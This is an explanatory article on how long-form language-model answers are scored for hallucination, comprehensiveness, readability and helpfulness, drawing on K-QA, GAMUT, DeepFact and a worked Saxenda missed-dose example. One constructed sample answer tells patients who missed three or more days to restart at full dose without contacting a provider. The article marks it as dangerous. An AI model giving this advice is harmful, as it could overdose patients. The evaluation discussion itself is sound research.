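# Hallucination and comprehensiveness as criteria for judging long-form answers, and how they differ from readability and helpfulness

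## What hallucination, comprehensiveness, readability and helpfulness each ask of an answer

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a question or instruction. Researchers call its replies long-form answers when they run from several sentences to several pages and contain many separate pieces of information. Two good long-form answers to the same question may share almost no wording. Evaluators cannot simply mark such answers right or wrong, so they judge them by criteria such as hallucination, comprehensiveness, readability and helpfulness.

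Hallucination is false or unsupported content. Comprehensiveness, also called coverage or completeness, is the extent to which an answer contains the information it should. Readability is how easily the intended reader can follow the answer, which depends on its clarity, order and fluency. Helpfulness is an overall judgement of how well the answer serves the person who asked, and evaluators usually record it as a single rating or a choice between two answers. The same answers can rank differently on each of the four criteria, as the example of a patient's question about a weight-loss drug shows.

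### A missed dose and three answers

Saxenda is the brand name of liraglutide, which people inject once a day to lose weight. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *OLAPH*, a paper on training models to answer medical questions, used a question about it as the worked example in their instructions to GPT-4, a model from OpenAI. The patient wants to know what happens after a missed dose. With the question comes a reference answer, which is an answer that evaluators prepare in advance and score other answers against. A breakdown of the reference answer into six statements follows. Five are must-have statements, facts that an answer has to include to be medically accurate:

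- Take the missed dose on the same day, as soon as you remember it.
- Take the next dose as usual the day after.
- Do not take an extra dose to catch up.
- Do not take a larger dose to catch up.
- After three or more days without the drug, ask a healthcare provider how to restart.

The sixth statement, which describes what Saxenda is for, is nice-to-have, meaning supplementary. *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024), a test set of real patients' questions, introduced both labels, along with formulas for hallucination and comprehensiveness.

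The patient could get three answers. The short answer is correct but incomplete: "Do not take an extra dose to make up for the one you missed. Take your next dose tomorrow at the usual time."

The full answer opens with a sentence on what Saxenda is for, then gives the first four must-have statements correctly. It ends: "If you have missed three days or more, restart at your usual full dose. There is no need to contact your healthcare provider first."

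The vague answer is fluent and its tone is kind: "Missing a dose now and then is very common, so try not to worry. What matters most is getting back to your routine in a way that is safe for you. Your healthcare provider or pharmacist can advise you on the best next step."

The last lines of the full answer are dangerous. Under the current US label (FDA, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, February 2026), a patient who has gone more than three days without Saxenda should go back to the starting dose of 0.6 mg and build up to 3 mg again over several weeks, to reduce the risk of stomach and bowel reactions. A patient on the usual 3 mg who followed the full answer would inject five times the recommended restarting dose. The label also lists reports of acute kidney injury in people taking liraglutide, most of whom had first become dehydrated from nausea, vomiting or diarrhoea.

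### From an answer to a score

To score answers like these, evaluators divide the text into claims. A claim is one checkable statement, small enough to be true or false on its own. Dividing too finely can change what a statement means, so Manes and colleagues instructed the doctors who prepared their statements to keep a condition attached to its consequence. If an evaluator cut the three-day rule down to "contact a healthcare provider", the vague answer could earn credit for a rule it does not contain. Alternatives also have to stay together. For a diabetic patient with high blood pressure, a doctor may recommend ACE inhibitors or ARBs, two families of drugs, but not both. If each family had its own statement, an answer that recommended the harmful combination would get full marks. Hedges also matter, because "X is likely true" and "X is true" are different claims, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues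 (2025) point out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*.

The evaluator then compares the answer with each prepared statement. An answer entails a statement if anyone who accepts the answer must also accept the statement. It contradicts the statement if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise it is neutral, including when it doesn't address the statement. In one of Manes and colleagues' examples, an answer about a young woman's pain in the lower right abdomen lists an ovarian cyst and an ectopic pregnancy as possible causes but leaves out appendicitis. It does not contradict the statement that appendicitis is a possible cause, because it never rules appendicitis out. In a more debatable example, the answer advises diabetics to limit sweets to once or twice a week, and the statement recommends avoiding them. Manes and colleagues label this a contradiction, though a doctor could also see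 a difference of degree.

For the six statements about Saxenda, the labels come out like this:

| Answer | Entails | Contradicts | Neutral | Must-have statements it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Full | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 of 5 |
| Vague | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 of 5 |

The short answer and the vague answer tie for first on hallucination, and the full answer comes last. The full answer scores by far the highest on comprehensiveness, and the vague one scores zero. All three are easy to read, and the vague answer may well be the easiest because it contains no instructions to remember.

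How the answers rank on helpfulness depends on the patient. Someone who forgot this morning's injection can follow the full answer without being affected by its error. For someone who has gone four days without the drug, only the erroneous part applies. The short answer would not protect that second patient either. Its advice to take the next dose as usual is right after one missed dose, but after four it leads to the same full-strength injection. An omission can lead to the same mistake as a false statement, which is a good reason to define must-have statements by what medical accuracy requires.

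Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct or supported, and factual recall is the share of the required facts that the answer contains. The table's comprehensiveness score is factual recall over the must-have statements. Precision depends on how the evaluator divides the answer into claims. Judged against the reference answer, the full answer makes five correct claims and two false ones, so its precision is 71%. An evaluator who counts the two false sentences as one claim gets 83%.

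Manes and colleagues liken their hallucination score to precision. Both share a weakness, since an answer that says nothing contains no errors. But precision counts the answer's own claims, while the hallucination score counts the experts' statements that the answer contradicts, so one piece of bad advice can count several times. If the full answer had recommended a double dose the next day, it would have contradicted three must-have statements: the two against extra and larger doses, and the one about taking the next dose as usual.

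All of this is pointwise scoring, in which the evaluator scores each answer alone. In pairwise scoring, the evaluator sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Jeong and colleagues did both, scoring models' answers one at a time against the statements and asking three medical experts to choose between GPT-4's answers and doctors' answers on nine criteria. A written list of criteria like this is called a rubric, and many rubrics weight each criterion.

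Two of the nine criteria correspond roughly to comprehensiveness and hallucination. For the first, experts choose which answer omits more important information. For the second, they choose which contains more content that it shouldn't, because it is inaccurate or irrelevant. The second criterion therefore puts the full answer's restart advice in the same category as its harmless opening, which explains Saxenda to a person who already takes it. A pairwise choice also doesn't show how far each answer falls short. If an expert finds that the vague answer omits more than the short one, the choice doesn't record that the short one lacks three of the five required facts.

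The evaluator can be a person or a model judge, which is a language model that scores or compares answers. Manes and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide whether an answer entailed or contradicted each statement. To save money, Jeong and colleagues used BioBERT, a smaller model for biomedical text.

### Three meanings of hallucination

The table counted contradictions of the known facts on the list. Other evaluators count claims that a given source does not support, and others count claims that are false, whatever any list or source contains. Liu and colleagues trace these differences to the history of the word. Machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the original text. Summarisation researchers extended it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true, and came to distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from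 extrinsic ones, which nobody can verify from it. Once models were answering questions from memory, without a source document, "hallucination" increasingly meant a fluent but factually wrong statement.

Recent surveys define hallucination differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it broadly as "plausible yet nonfactual content", meaning content that is false about the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes mismatches with either the input or real-world knowledge.

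Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on whether it is checked against the supplied passage or against real-world facts. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies open factual questions might not, because it is true.

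Similarly, an answer about Saxenda might include the true claim that patients inject the drug under the skin. The reference answer does not mention this, so an evaluator who checks only the reference answer will find no support for it. Another answer might include the claim that patients must inject Saxenda on an empty stomach. This is false, because the FDA label allows injection with or without food, but it contradicts none of the six statements.

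The first must-have statement is the awkward case because the advice on missed doses varies by date and country. The US *Medication Guide* of December 2014, a leaflet for patients, contains the same advice as the reference answer, which is to use a missed dose as soon as you remember. In the patient guide in the 2026 FDA label, the advice is now just to take the next dose as usual on the following day. In Britain, under emc's *Saxenda 6 mg/mL solution for injection in pre-filled pen*, a patient leaflet revised in August 2025, patients who remember within 12 hours should inject at once, and those who remember later should skip the dose.

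The full answer's same-day advice matches the reference answer but conflicts with the current US guide, and whether it is right in Britain depends on the time of day. An answer that followed the current US guide exactly would contradict a must-have statement, so an evaluator using the list would record a hallucination. An answer can therefore be grounded, meaning that a stated source supports its claims, and still be wrong if the source is wrong.

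Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state what they are checking against. Evaluators would specify what counts as true, which part of that the model could see, and how to resolve conflicts between sources. Each claim in the answer is then true, false or unknown by that standard, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. An evaluator would have to name a Saxenda guide to check against, though this would not settle which guide is right. The scheme also narrows the term "hallucination". If the reference answer were the only standard, the claim about injecting under the skin would be unknown and so not a hallucination, although it would be one under the older summarisation usage.

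### Who can check each criterion

A reader can judge readability immediately from the text alone. If a patient gets lost in the third sentence, an expert cannot overrule the patient's judgment. An expert may even be a worse judge, because terms that a doctor reads easily can confuse a patient. For this reason, Manes and colleagues had their doctors write reference answers for a lay audience.

Checking for hallucination requires evidence from outside the answer. The full answer's restart advice has the same tone and grammar as the correct sentences before it. Manes and colleagues found a real error of this kind in a model's claim that Buspar, a drug for anxiety, and Zoloft, an antidepressant, had no known major interactions. According to the doctors, the combination may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially dangerous drug reaction. The researchers warn that everyday users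 may not notice such errors. In their survey *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025) note that explanations, too, can be fluent but incorrect or irrelevant. They describe checks that trace each claim to journal articles, clinical guidelines or medical databases. A patient with the right leaflet could do the same for Saxenda. Where guidelines are changing or experts disagree, Wang and colleagues regard review by clinicians as the best available standard.

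Comprehensiveness is harder to check than hallucination, because a false sentence is in the answer and can be looked up. Nothing in the short answer points to the three-day rule, so a patient would have to know the rule already to notice that it is missing. The checker needs a list of required facts, and someone has to decide what belongs on it for a given audience. The FDA label gives prescribers the exact restarting dose, while its guide for patients tells them to call their provider. Jeong and colleagues' list includes the instruction to call but omits the dose, which seems reasonable for a patient but would be a serious gap for a nurse.

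A second answer can partly replace the list. A patient who reads the short and full answers side by side will notice that a gap of several days needs separate treatment. But the full answer's sentence about that gap is false, so the patient may prefer the full answer because of its error. Comparing the two answers also won't reveal anything that both omit.

People can always report whether an answer seemed helpful to them, but their rating combines the other three criteria with tone and fit to their situation, in proportions they seldom state and may not know. Wang and colleagues suggest that a correct answer with no rationale may be less useful in practice than a slightly incomplete one with a solid explanation that a clinician can follow up. This view accepts some loss of coverage in return for reasoning, and another doctor might disagree if the missing piece were a warning. Raters also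 can only weigh the faults they notice. A patient who picks the full Saxenda answer over the short one may have accepted some risk of error in return for more information, or may not know the answer contains an error, and the recorded choice is the same in both cases.

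## Scoring answers against an expert list of required points

Evaluators scored texts by the facts they contained long before today's chatbots. According to *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, did this in a 2003 test of question-answering programs. They listed the "nuggets" of information relevant to each question and marked as vital those that a good response had to contain. A year later, Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the pyramid method for scoring summaries, which gives more weight to content that appears in more human-written summaries.

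### K-QA

Manes and colleagues applied the idea to medical chatbots in January 2024. Most of them worked for K Health, whose patients exchange text messages with doctors. They used a classifier and filtering rules to pull about 26,000 questions from those conversations. A medical professional then read every question and kept those that a doctor could answer without knowing the patient's history. The reviewer kept "How do Genital herpes and HPV differ?", for example, but rejected "Can this allergic reaction be related to my age?" The final set, K-QA, has 1,212 questions.

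Six of the company's doctors wrote reference answers for 201 of the questions, using medical references such as UpToDate and PubMed but no language model, and another physician reviewed their work. Six different doctors then split the answers into statements, starting from a breakdown that GPT-4 proposed, and decided together which statements were must-have. This produced 1,589 statements, about eight per answer, with 892 must-have and 697 nice-to-have.

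Written as formulas, the two scores from the Saxenda example are:

> comprehensiveness = must-have statements the answer entails ÷ all must-have statements

> hallucination = number of statements, of either kind, that the answer contradicts

Comprehensiveness is the share of must-have statements that an answer includes, while hallucination is the number of must-have and nice-to-have statements that it contradicts, with both kinds counted equally. Manes and colleagues left nice-to-have statements out of the comprehensiveness score because they thought the choice of such statements somewhat arbitrary. MedLFQA, the question set used in OLAPH, reuses both formulas.

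To check how well GPT-4 scored the answers, three physicians labelled 402 statements against 50 of the models' answers. Pairs of physicians agreed 83.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4's labels matched the physicians' majority label 83.0% of the time, about as often as the physicians agreed with one another.

The 83% agreement is reassuring for comprehensiveness but less so for hallucination, because contradictions are rare. At the rates Manes and colleagues later reported, 50 answers would contain between 8 and 28 contradictions, while a 17% disagreement rate means about 68 disputed labels. GPT-4 could therefore have mislabeled most of the contradictions and still reached 83%.

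The researchers tested seven models, some of them in several set-ups. In some runs the prompt included three worked examples, and in others the model could draw on passages retrieved from public medical websites. All of these models are now long out of date, but the pattern in their scores is still instructive:

| Model and set-up | Comprehensiveness (%) | Hallucination | Questions answered (%) | Words per answer |
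|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAlpaca 7B | 31.4 | 56.7 | 100 | 49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.2 | 27.9 | 100 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5, retrieval | 50.5 | 17.9 | 89 | 96 |
| GPT-3.5, examples and retrieval | 62.9 | 15.4 | 96 | 173 |
| GPT-4 | 57.5 | 23.9 | 100 | 63 |
| GPT-4, examples | 67.7 | 25.4 | 100 | 133 |

The hallucination column appears to give the number of contradicted statements per 100 answers, rather than the percentage of statements contradicted. Manes and colleagues describe the best score, 15.4, as roughly 30 contradicted statements in all. Thirty-one contradictions in 201 answers is 15.4 per 100 answers, whereas 15.4% of the 1,589 statements would be about 245. When they left out the questions that this model declined to answer, its score rose to 16.1, which is what 31 contradictions in the remaining 193 answers would give.

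GPT-4 with examples therefore contradicted the doctors about 51 times, compared with 31 for GPT-3.5 with examples and retrieval. It also covered 4.8 percentage points more of the required content, or very roughly 40 more must-have statements. The GPT-3.5 set-up thus omits about two more must-have statements for each contradiction it avoids, and neither formula can be used to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

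The two scores sometimes rank models the same way. MedAlpaca, a model trained for medicine, did worst on both, and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on both when neither was given examples. Manes and colleagues suggest that the larger GPT model introduced more hallucinations, but this holds in only three of the four set-ups they compared.

When examples were added to the prompt, GPT-4's answers doubled in length and its comprehensiveness rose by ten points. Some of that rise probably came from telling the model what kind of content the doctors' lists contained. The prompt with the examples told it to include relevant information the patient had not asked for, and to cover groups such as children and pregnant women. One example criticized an answer about the antibiotic Macrobid for not warning against use in the last weeks of pregnancy.

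### What a count of contradictions misses

An empty answer gets a perfect hallucination score because it contains no contradictions. In Manes and colleagues' tests, the simpler retrieval prompt told models to reply only "I don't know" if the sources lacked the answer, and GPT-3.5 left 11% of the questions unanswered with this prompt. A refusal may well be better for a patient than bad advice, but a low hallucination score can mean either that a model's answers are more accurate or that they contain less information. Comprehensiveness helps distinguish the two, because a refusal scores zero on it.

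Invented claims are harder to catch. An invented claim, like the false claim that patients must inject Saxenda on an empty stomach, doesn't lower the score if the doctors' list doesn't address it, because the scorer doesn't check each claim in the answer.

Longer answers have more room for such claims. The doctors' answers in K-QA average 89 words, about half the length of those from GPT-3.5 with examples and retrieval. The reference answers in *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, come from four to six experts per question and average 94 words, while typical model answers run from 200 to 500.

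Counting only contradictions can miss many unsupported claims. In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a model about Chinese diabetes guidelines and counted conflicts with the guidelines separately from claims that the evidence did not support. When the model answered from memory, 16.3% of its answers conflicted with the evidence, but 72.1% of its claims lacked support. The two rates are not directly comparable, since the first is a share of answers to 301 questions and the second is a share of claims across 440 questions, with partly supported claims counted as half. Unsupported claims may also be true, but they made up most of what the model wrote.

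To test the problem directly, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took answers from OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert a single clinical error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication. They then scored both versions on three medical benchmarks, using each benchmark's own rubric. The best known of these is OpenAI's HealthBench. Its criteria carry between −10 and +10 points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025), so its rubrics can list errors to penalise as well as facts to reward.

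On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie between the original answer and the one with the error. Farrow and colleagues also calculated the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half. This share would be 0.5 if the error never affected the score and 1 if it always lowered it. HealthBench had the highest value, 0.599. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, perhaps because it has only about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in HealthBench.

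A rubric catches an error reliably only if one of its criteria includes the fact that the error changes. Wrong treatments are fairly easy to anticipate, but wrong doses, wrong numerical thresholds and added claims are not, because they can take so many forms. Dose and threshold errors were among the least often caught, even though the clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed that such errors could change a patient's diagnosis or management.

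The errors were planted, and a few of the 13 types, such as omission and overconfidence, are not false statements in the ordinary sense. The original answers may also have contained mistakes. But the two versions differed only in the planted error, so a tie means the rubric gave that error no weight.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, adding a criterion for each type of error, caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence but also led the grader to flag real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. The second was to check answers claim by claim against search results, using 380 pairs that HealthBench had scored as ties. This method selected the planted error for checking in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody verified whether those claims were wrong.

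### GAMUT

K-QA reports omissions and contradictions as two separate scores. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) combines them into one. Meta released the paper's benchmark, GAMUT, in August 2026. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A typical question asks for the name of the dish in the photograph, its key ingredients and how to prepare it.

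Chen and colleagues object to lists in which every fact is separately required. If someone asks which traditional dishes use an ingredient, a good answer names several, but no particular dish has to be among them. K-QA's instructions to its doctors dealt with such cases by merging the options into a single nice-to-have statement, so an answer got no credit for covering them. GAMUT has five types of item:

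- Simple knowledge is a single fact, such as the name of the dish.
- A strict list is a set in which every item is required, such as the core ingredients.
- A flexible list is a pool of options from which an answer must name enough.
- A process is a series of steps whose order matters.
- A relationship is a connection or contrast between two things.

Each item also belongs to one of three tiers of importance: Answer-Critical, Valuable or Context. Fixed rules then convert the items into simple checks that a model judge can apply one by one. For example, an Answer-Critical flexible list of seven dishes becomes one Answer-Critical check, "mention at least 2 of the following", and seven Valuable checks, one per dish. A process becomes one check for each step and at least one more for their order. The average question has about 15 checks, and 98% of questions have at least one item that is more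 than a simple fact.

For each check, the judge decides whether the answer meets it, partially meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks with each verdict, the score for a tier is:

> s = (M + λP + μC) ÷ (M + P + S + |μ|C)

Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so a partly met check gets half credit, and μ to −2, so a contradiction lowers the score more than an omission does. The overall score is a weighted average of the three tiers, with weights of 0.6 for Answer-Critical, 0.3 for Valuable and 0.1 for Context.

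To see what the penalty does, take a tier of ten checks and an answer that meets six of them and leaves out the other four. It scores 6 ÷ 10, or 0.60. Now suppose the model attempts the other four points as well and gets some of them wrong:

| Answer | If contradictions counted as omissions | With μ = −1 | With μ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 met, 4 missing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 7 met, 3 contradicted | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
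| 8 met, 2 contradicted | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 9 met, 1 contradicted | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

If two of the four extra points are right and two are wrong, the bolder answer scores (8 − 4) ÷ (8 + 4), or 0.33, less than the cautious answer. At μ = −1 the two answers would tie, and if contradictions counted as omissions, the bolder answer would score much higher. At GAMUT's setting, attempting all four extra points raises a model's score only if it gets at least three right.

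The effect on the overall score also depends on the tier. Scoring 0.33 instead of 0.60 lowers it by 16 points out of 100 if the checks are Answer-Critical, but by less than 3 if they are Context. A false statement about a background point therefore lowers the score only a little, even if it could do harm.

An empty answer scores 0 under this rule, which deals with the first of K-QA's problems. Invented claims remain a problem because naming a dish outside the list of seven doesn't change the score, so an invented dish could go unpenalized.

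Chen and colleagues tested 14 models. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Met (%) | Partly met (%) | Missing (%) | Contradicted (%) | GAMUT score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 11.5 | 29.2 | 4.1 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.3 | 13.5 | 38.6 | 2.6 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 11.5 | 30.5 | 5.9 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o | 29.7 | 12.6 | 54.3 | 3.4 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 39.4 | 12.1 | 39.8 | 8.7 | 33.0 |
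| Llama 3.2 11B | 14.2 | 9.2 | 68.3 | 8.3 | 5.1 |

The best score was 58.7%, and the worst was barely above what a blank answer would get. Recognising the object in the photograph is part of the difficulty. When the researchers named the object in the question and stopped checking whether answers identified it, scores rose by 7 to 22 points, and the best reached 73.7%.

GPT-4o ranks just above Qwen3-VL 235B even though it met far fewer checks. The penalty for contradictions seems to explain this. With all checks pooled regardless of tier, Qwen leads by 45% to 36% when contradictions count as omissions, but GPT-4o leads by 28% to 26% when μ is −2. Claude Opus 4.8 overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same way. Chen and colleagues give no results for other penalties or tier weights, so it is unclear how many other places in the ranking depend on these choices.

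They did test judges other than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main one. Claude Opus 4.8 produced an identical ranking, with every score within two points of Gemini's. Qwen3-VL 235B was more lenient and reversed the order of both pairs just mentioned. Chen and colleagues conclude that no judge favours its own answers. That is convincing for Gemini and Claude, but Qwen scored its own answers 11 points higher than Gemini did, a larger increase than it gave any other model. The second-largest increase, 9.3 points, went to the smaller Qwen3-VL 8B. This may be because models from the same family share mistaken beliefs, so the judge doesn't recognise the contradictions.

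Changing the judge does not test the lists either. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted GAMUT's rubrics from its own web searches, and a small in-house team revised them. The same model then ranked first. Almost all the items cite a web source that the team checked, which is good evidence that they are true but weaker evidence that a complete answer needs them. A model may also be more likely to cover points that it would have chosen itself.

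One of Chen and colleagues' headline findings is that omission was the main failure for almost every model. The method favours that result to some extent, because it counts any listed point that an answer omits but misses false statements that contradict none of the listed points. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark built on patient records, offers some independent support, since it also found that omission was the dominant failure and that models rarely fabricated clinical findings. Checking a finding against a patient's record is easier than checking a claim about the world, so the low fabrication rate may not carry over to open questions.

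### The cost and age of a list

K-QA's reference answers and statements took about 450 hours of doctors' time and cost roughly $29,500, nearly $150 for each of the 201 questions. Writing the answers accounted for almost 90% of the cost. Splitting them into statements and labelling these cost about $17 per question, so a list is fairly cheap to make when a trustworthy answer already exists.

Deciding which statements are must-have is a matter of judgement. K-QA's doctors settled their labels by discussion, so there is no record of how often they would have disagreed working alone. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) reused those labels and had GPT-4o choose the must-have statements for a second set of questions. A medical student who labelled 293 of the statements agreed with GPT-4o on 80.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.554. This check involved only one student and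 seven questions, but it suggests that many statements could reasonably be labelled either way.

Changing one statement's label can noticeably change a score. If the Saxenda statement about taking a missed dose on the same day became nice-to-have, the short answer's comprehensiveness would rise from 40% to 50%. Numerical weights raise the same difficulty. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people assigned its points without a transparent reason for ranking one item above another. *GAPS* instead derives each criterion from clinical guidelines.

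Guidelines change at very different speeds, however, and scoring against an old list can rank a better-informed model lower. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) compares older test questions about two cancers with the latest US guidelines. For liver cancer, 92.2% of the questions still matched, but the answers for the most common type of lung cancer had changed drastically. On the outdated lung cancer questions, every model trained on newer guidance scored below the original model.

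Lists can also stop being useful as models improve. *InclusionMed* (2026) found that scores had reached their ceiling on the tested versions of three medical knowledge benchmarks, and that HealthBench did little to distinguish current models. Older benchmarks are often hard to reassess, since only 104 of the 388 that the paper considered came with enough material to reproduce them directly.

One way to deal with outdated guidance is to test for it. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) has a model compare an older edition of *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference, with the current one and write test cases about what has changed. The model also writes test cases about differences between the US and international editions, where the correct answer can depend on the country, as with a missed dose of Saxenda.

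## Measuring hallucination without a reference answer

A list written by experts catches only the errors they thought to cover. Evaluators can instead check each claim in the answer against evidence. This method doesn't require a new list for each question, and most recent hallucination figures for long answers come from some version of it.

### The split-search-verify pipeline

The standard procedure has six steps, and language models usually carry out all of them:

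1. Split the answer into claims. "Saxenda is a daily injection that you must take on an empty stomach" contains two.
2. Make each claim self-contained. A search engine can do nothing with "you must take it on an empty stomach" until "it" becomes "Saxenda".
3. Discard whatever nobody can check, such as "try not to worry".
4. Search for evidence about each remaining claim.
5. Compare the claim with the evidence and give a verdict, such as "supported" or "unsupported".
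6. Aggregate the verdicts, usually into the share of claims that the evidence supports (factual precision) or the share that it doesn't (the hallucination rate).

FActScore (2023) established the approach by checking model-written biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (2024), used Google instead, which extended the method to almost any topic. For each claim, a model writes five search queries, one after another, reads the results and decides whether they support the claim. VeriScore (2024) checked only verifiable claims and shortened the procedure to a single pass.

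SAFE checks claims against only the snippets on the search results page, a few lines per website. In *HalluHard*, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence may be in a table or footnote that no snippet shows. SAFE can then reject a true claim, or accept a false one because a snippet has similar wording. It works well for facts found in any encyclopedia, but current models rarely get those wrong. On LongFact, the question set that came with SAFE, GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1% even without web access.

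Newer checkers read the sources themselves. Fan and colleagues' judge opens web pages and PDFs, selects about 1,500 words of relevant text and keeps searching, for up to five rounds, until it has enough to decide. Two postgraduates tested it by spending around ten hours labelling some 120 claims from ten answers. The judge matched their agreed labels on whether a source supported the claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The judge's lead over SAFE is about seven claims, so this test alone is weak evidence that reading the full text helps.

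### DeepFact

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on harder material in *DeepFact*. They studied deep research reports, which are long documents that a model writes after searching the web and combining many sources. Grading a checker requires correct labels, which usually come from experts, so they tested the experts first.

The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed six research questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. Deep research systems wrote a report on each question, and the specialist picked the three reports they felt most confident judging. The specialist then labelled about 40 sentences per report, which the researchers had selected for importance and risk of error.

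About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were real sentences in which the researchers had planted an error, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect, or a finding generalized beyond its field. The others were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The experts knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

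Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the 143 test sentences correctly. Of these sentences, 120 had planted errors, so someone who rejected every sentence would have scored 84%. The experts missed between 33 and 56 of the errors, depending on how many of the true sentences they recognised.

Huang and colleagues responded with a procedure they call Audit-then-Score, under which labels stay open to revision. When a checker disagrees with the current label, it has to submit a verdict with its evidence. An auditor compares this with the reasoning behind the existing label and changes the label only if the new case is stronger. The researchers score the checker after the revisions. In the study the original experts acted as auditors, and the checkers became stronger each round:

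| Round | Checker proposing changes | Expert accuracy on hidden tests | Sentences needing expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

In the first audit, the checker was right on about 73% of the tests, and the experts' final accuracy was higher, so they were not simply copying it. They accepted a correct objection on 22.4% of the tests, kept a correct answer despite a wrong objection on 13.3%, and gave up a correct answer because of the checker on only 2.8%. On another 11.2%, expert and checker were both wrong at the start and nothing changed. An audit can't fix an error that no checker flags. Some of the gain may also come simply from looking at the same sentences again.

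The whole benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert time. Round 0 took about two-thirds of the expert effort on the test set, and the revisions that raised accuracy by 30 points took the rest.

DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, reads the entire report for context, plans several searches, summarises the documents it finds and queries each one with detailed follow-up questions. With GPT-4.1, it agreed with the final labels on 83.4% of the test sentences, compared with 55.9% for SAFE and 52.5% for VeriScore using the same model. With GPT-5, it reached 87.2%.

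These scores are partly circular because versions of DeepFact-Eval proposed the label changes in the last two rounds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can fit a benchmark to a particular checker's tendencies, and they plan a new expert review whenever changes affect more than 5% of the labels. The hidden tests don't have this problem because their answers were fixed beforehand. Circularity could account for part of the 27-point lead over SAFE, but probably not all of it.

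The researchers also tested DeepFact-Eval on older benchmarks. It agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and they raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7% after reviewing the disagreements. This review could only raise the score, because it left out cases where the label and DeepFact-Eval were wrong in the same way, and those cases still counted as correct.

Careful checking is expensive. DeepFact-Eval costs about $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking ten related claims together lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim but also lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

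### Correcting for an imperfect checker

A checker's accuracy alone doesn't show how far it will distort a hallucination rate. Suppose that 5% of a model's claims are false, and that a checker catches 90% of false claims but also flags 10% of true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 45 of the 50 false ones and 95 of the 950 true ones. The reported hallucination rate is therefore 14%, nearly three times the real one, and about two-thirds of the flags are false alarms.

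If e is the true error rate, s the share of false claims that the checker catches, f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, and r the reported rate, then:

> r = s × e + f × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives the correction:

> e = (r − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example, e is (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.05. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

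The correction works only if s and f are accurate. If the checker flags 8% of true claims, a reported rate of 14% implies a true error rate of 7.3%, and if it flags 12%, the true rate is 2.6%. A validation on 120 claims, the number Fan and colleagues used, can estimate a false-alarm rate of 10% only to within about five percentage points either way. False alarms also make models look more alike than they are. If a second model made half as many false claims (2.5% instead of 5%), its reported rate would be 12%, only slightly better than 14%.

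Real checkers differ greatly in both kinds of error. The middle columns below are derived from Huang and colleagues' published scores, and the last column gives the formula's result for a report in which 5% of sentences are unsupported. GPT-Researcher is an open-source research agent that Huang's team adapted for checking.

| Checker (all with GPT-4.1) | Supported sentences wrongly flagged | Unsupported sentences caught | Reported rate if the true rate is 5% |
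|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 63% | about 77% | 64% |
| SAFE | 59% | about 80% | 60% |
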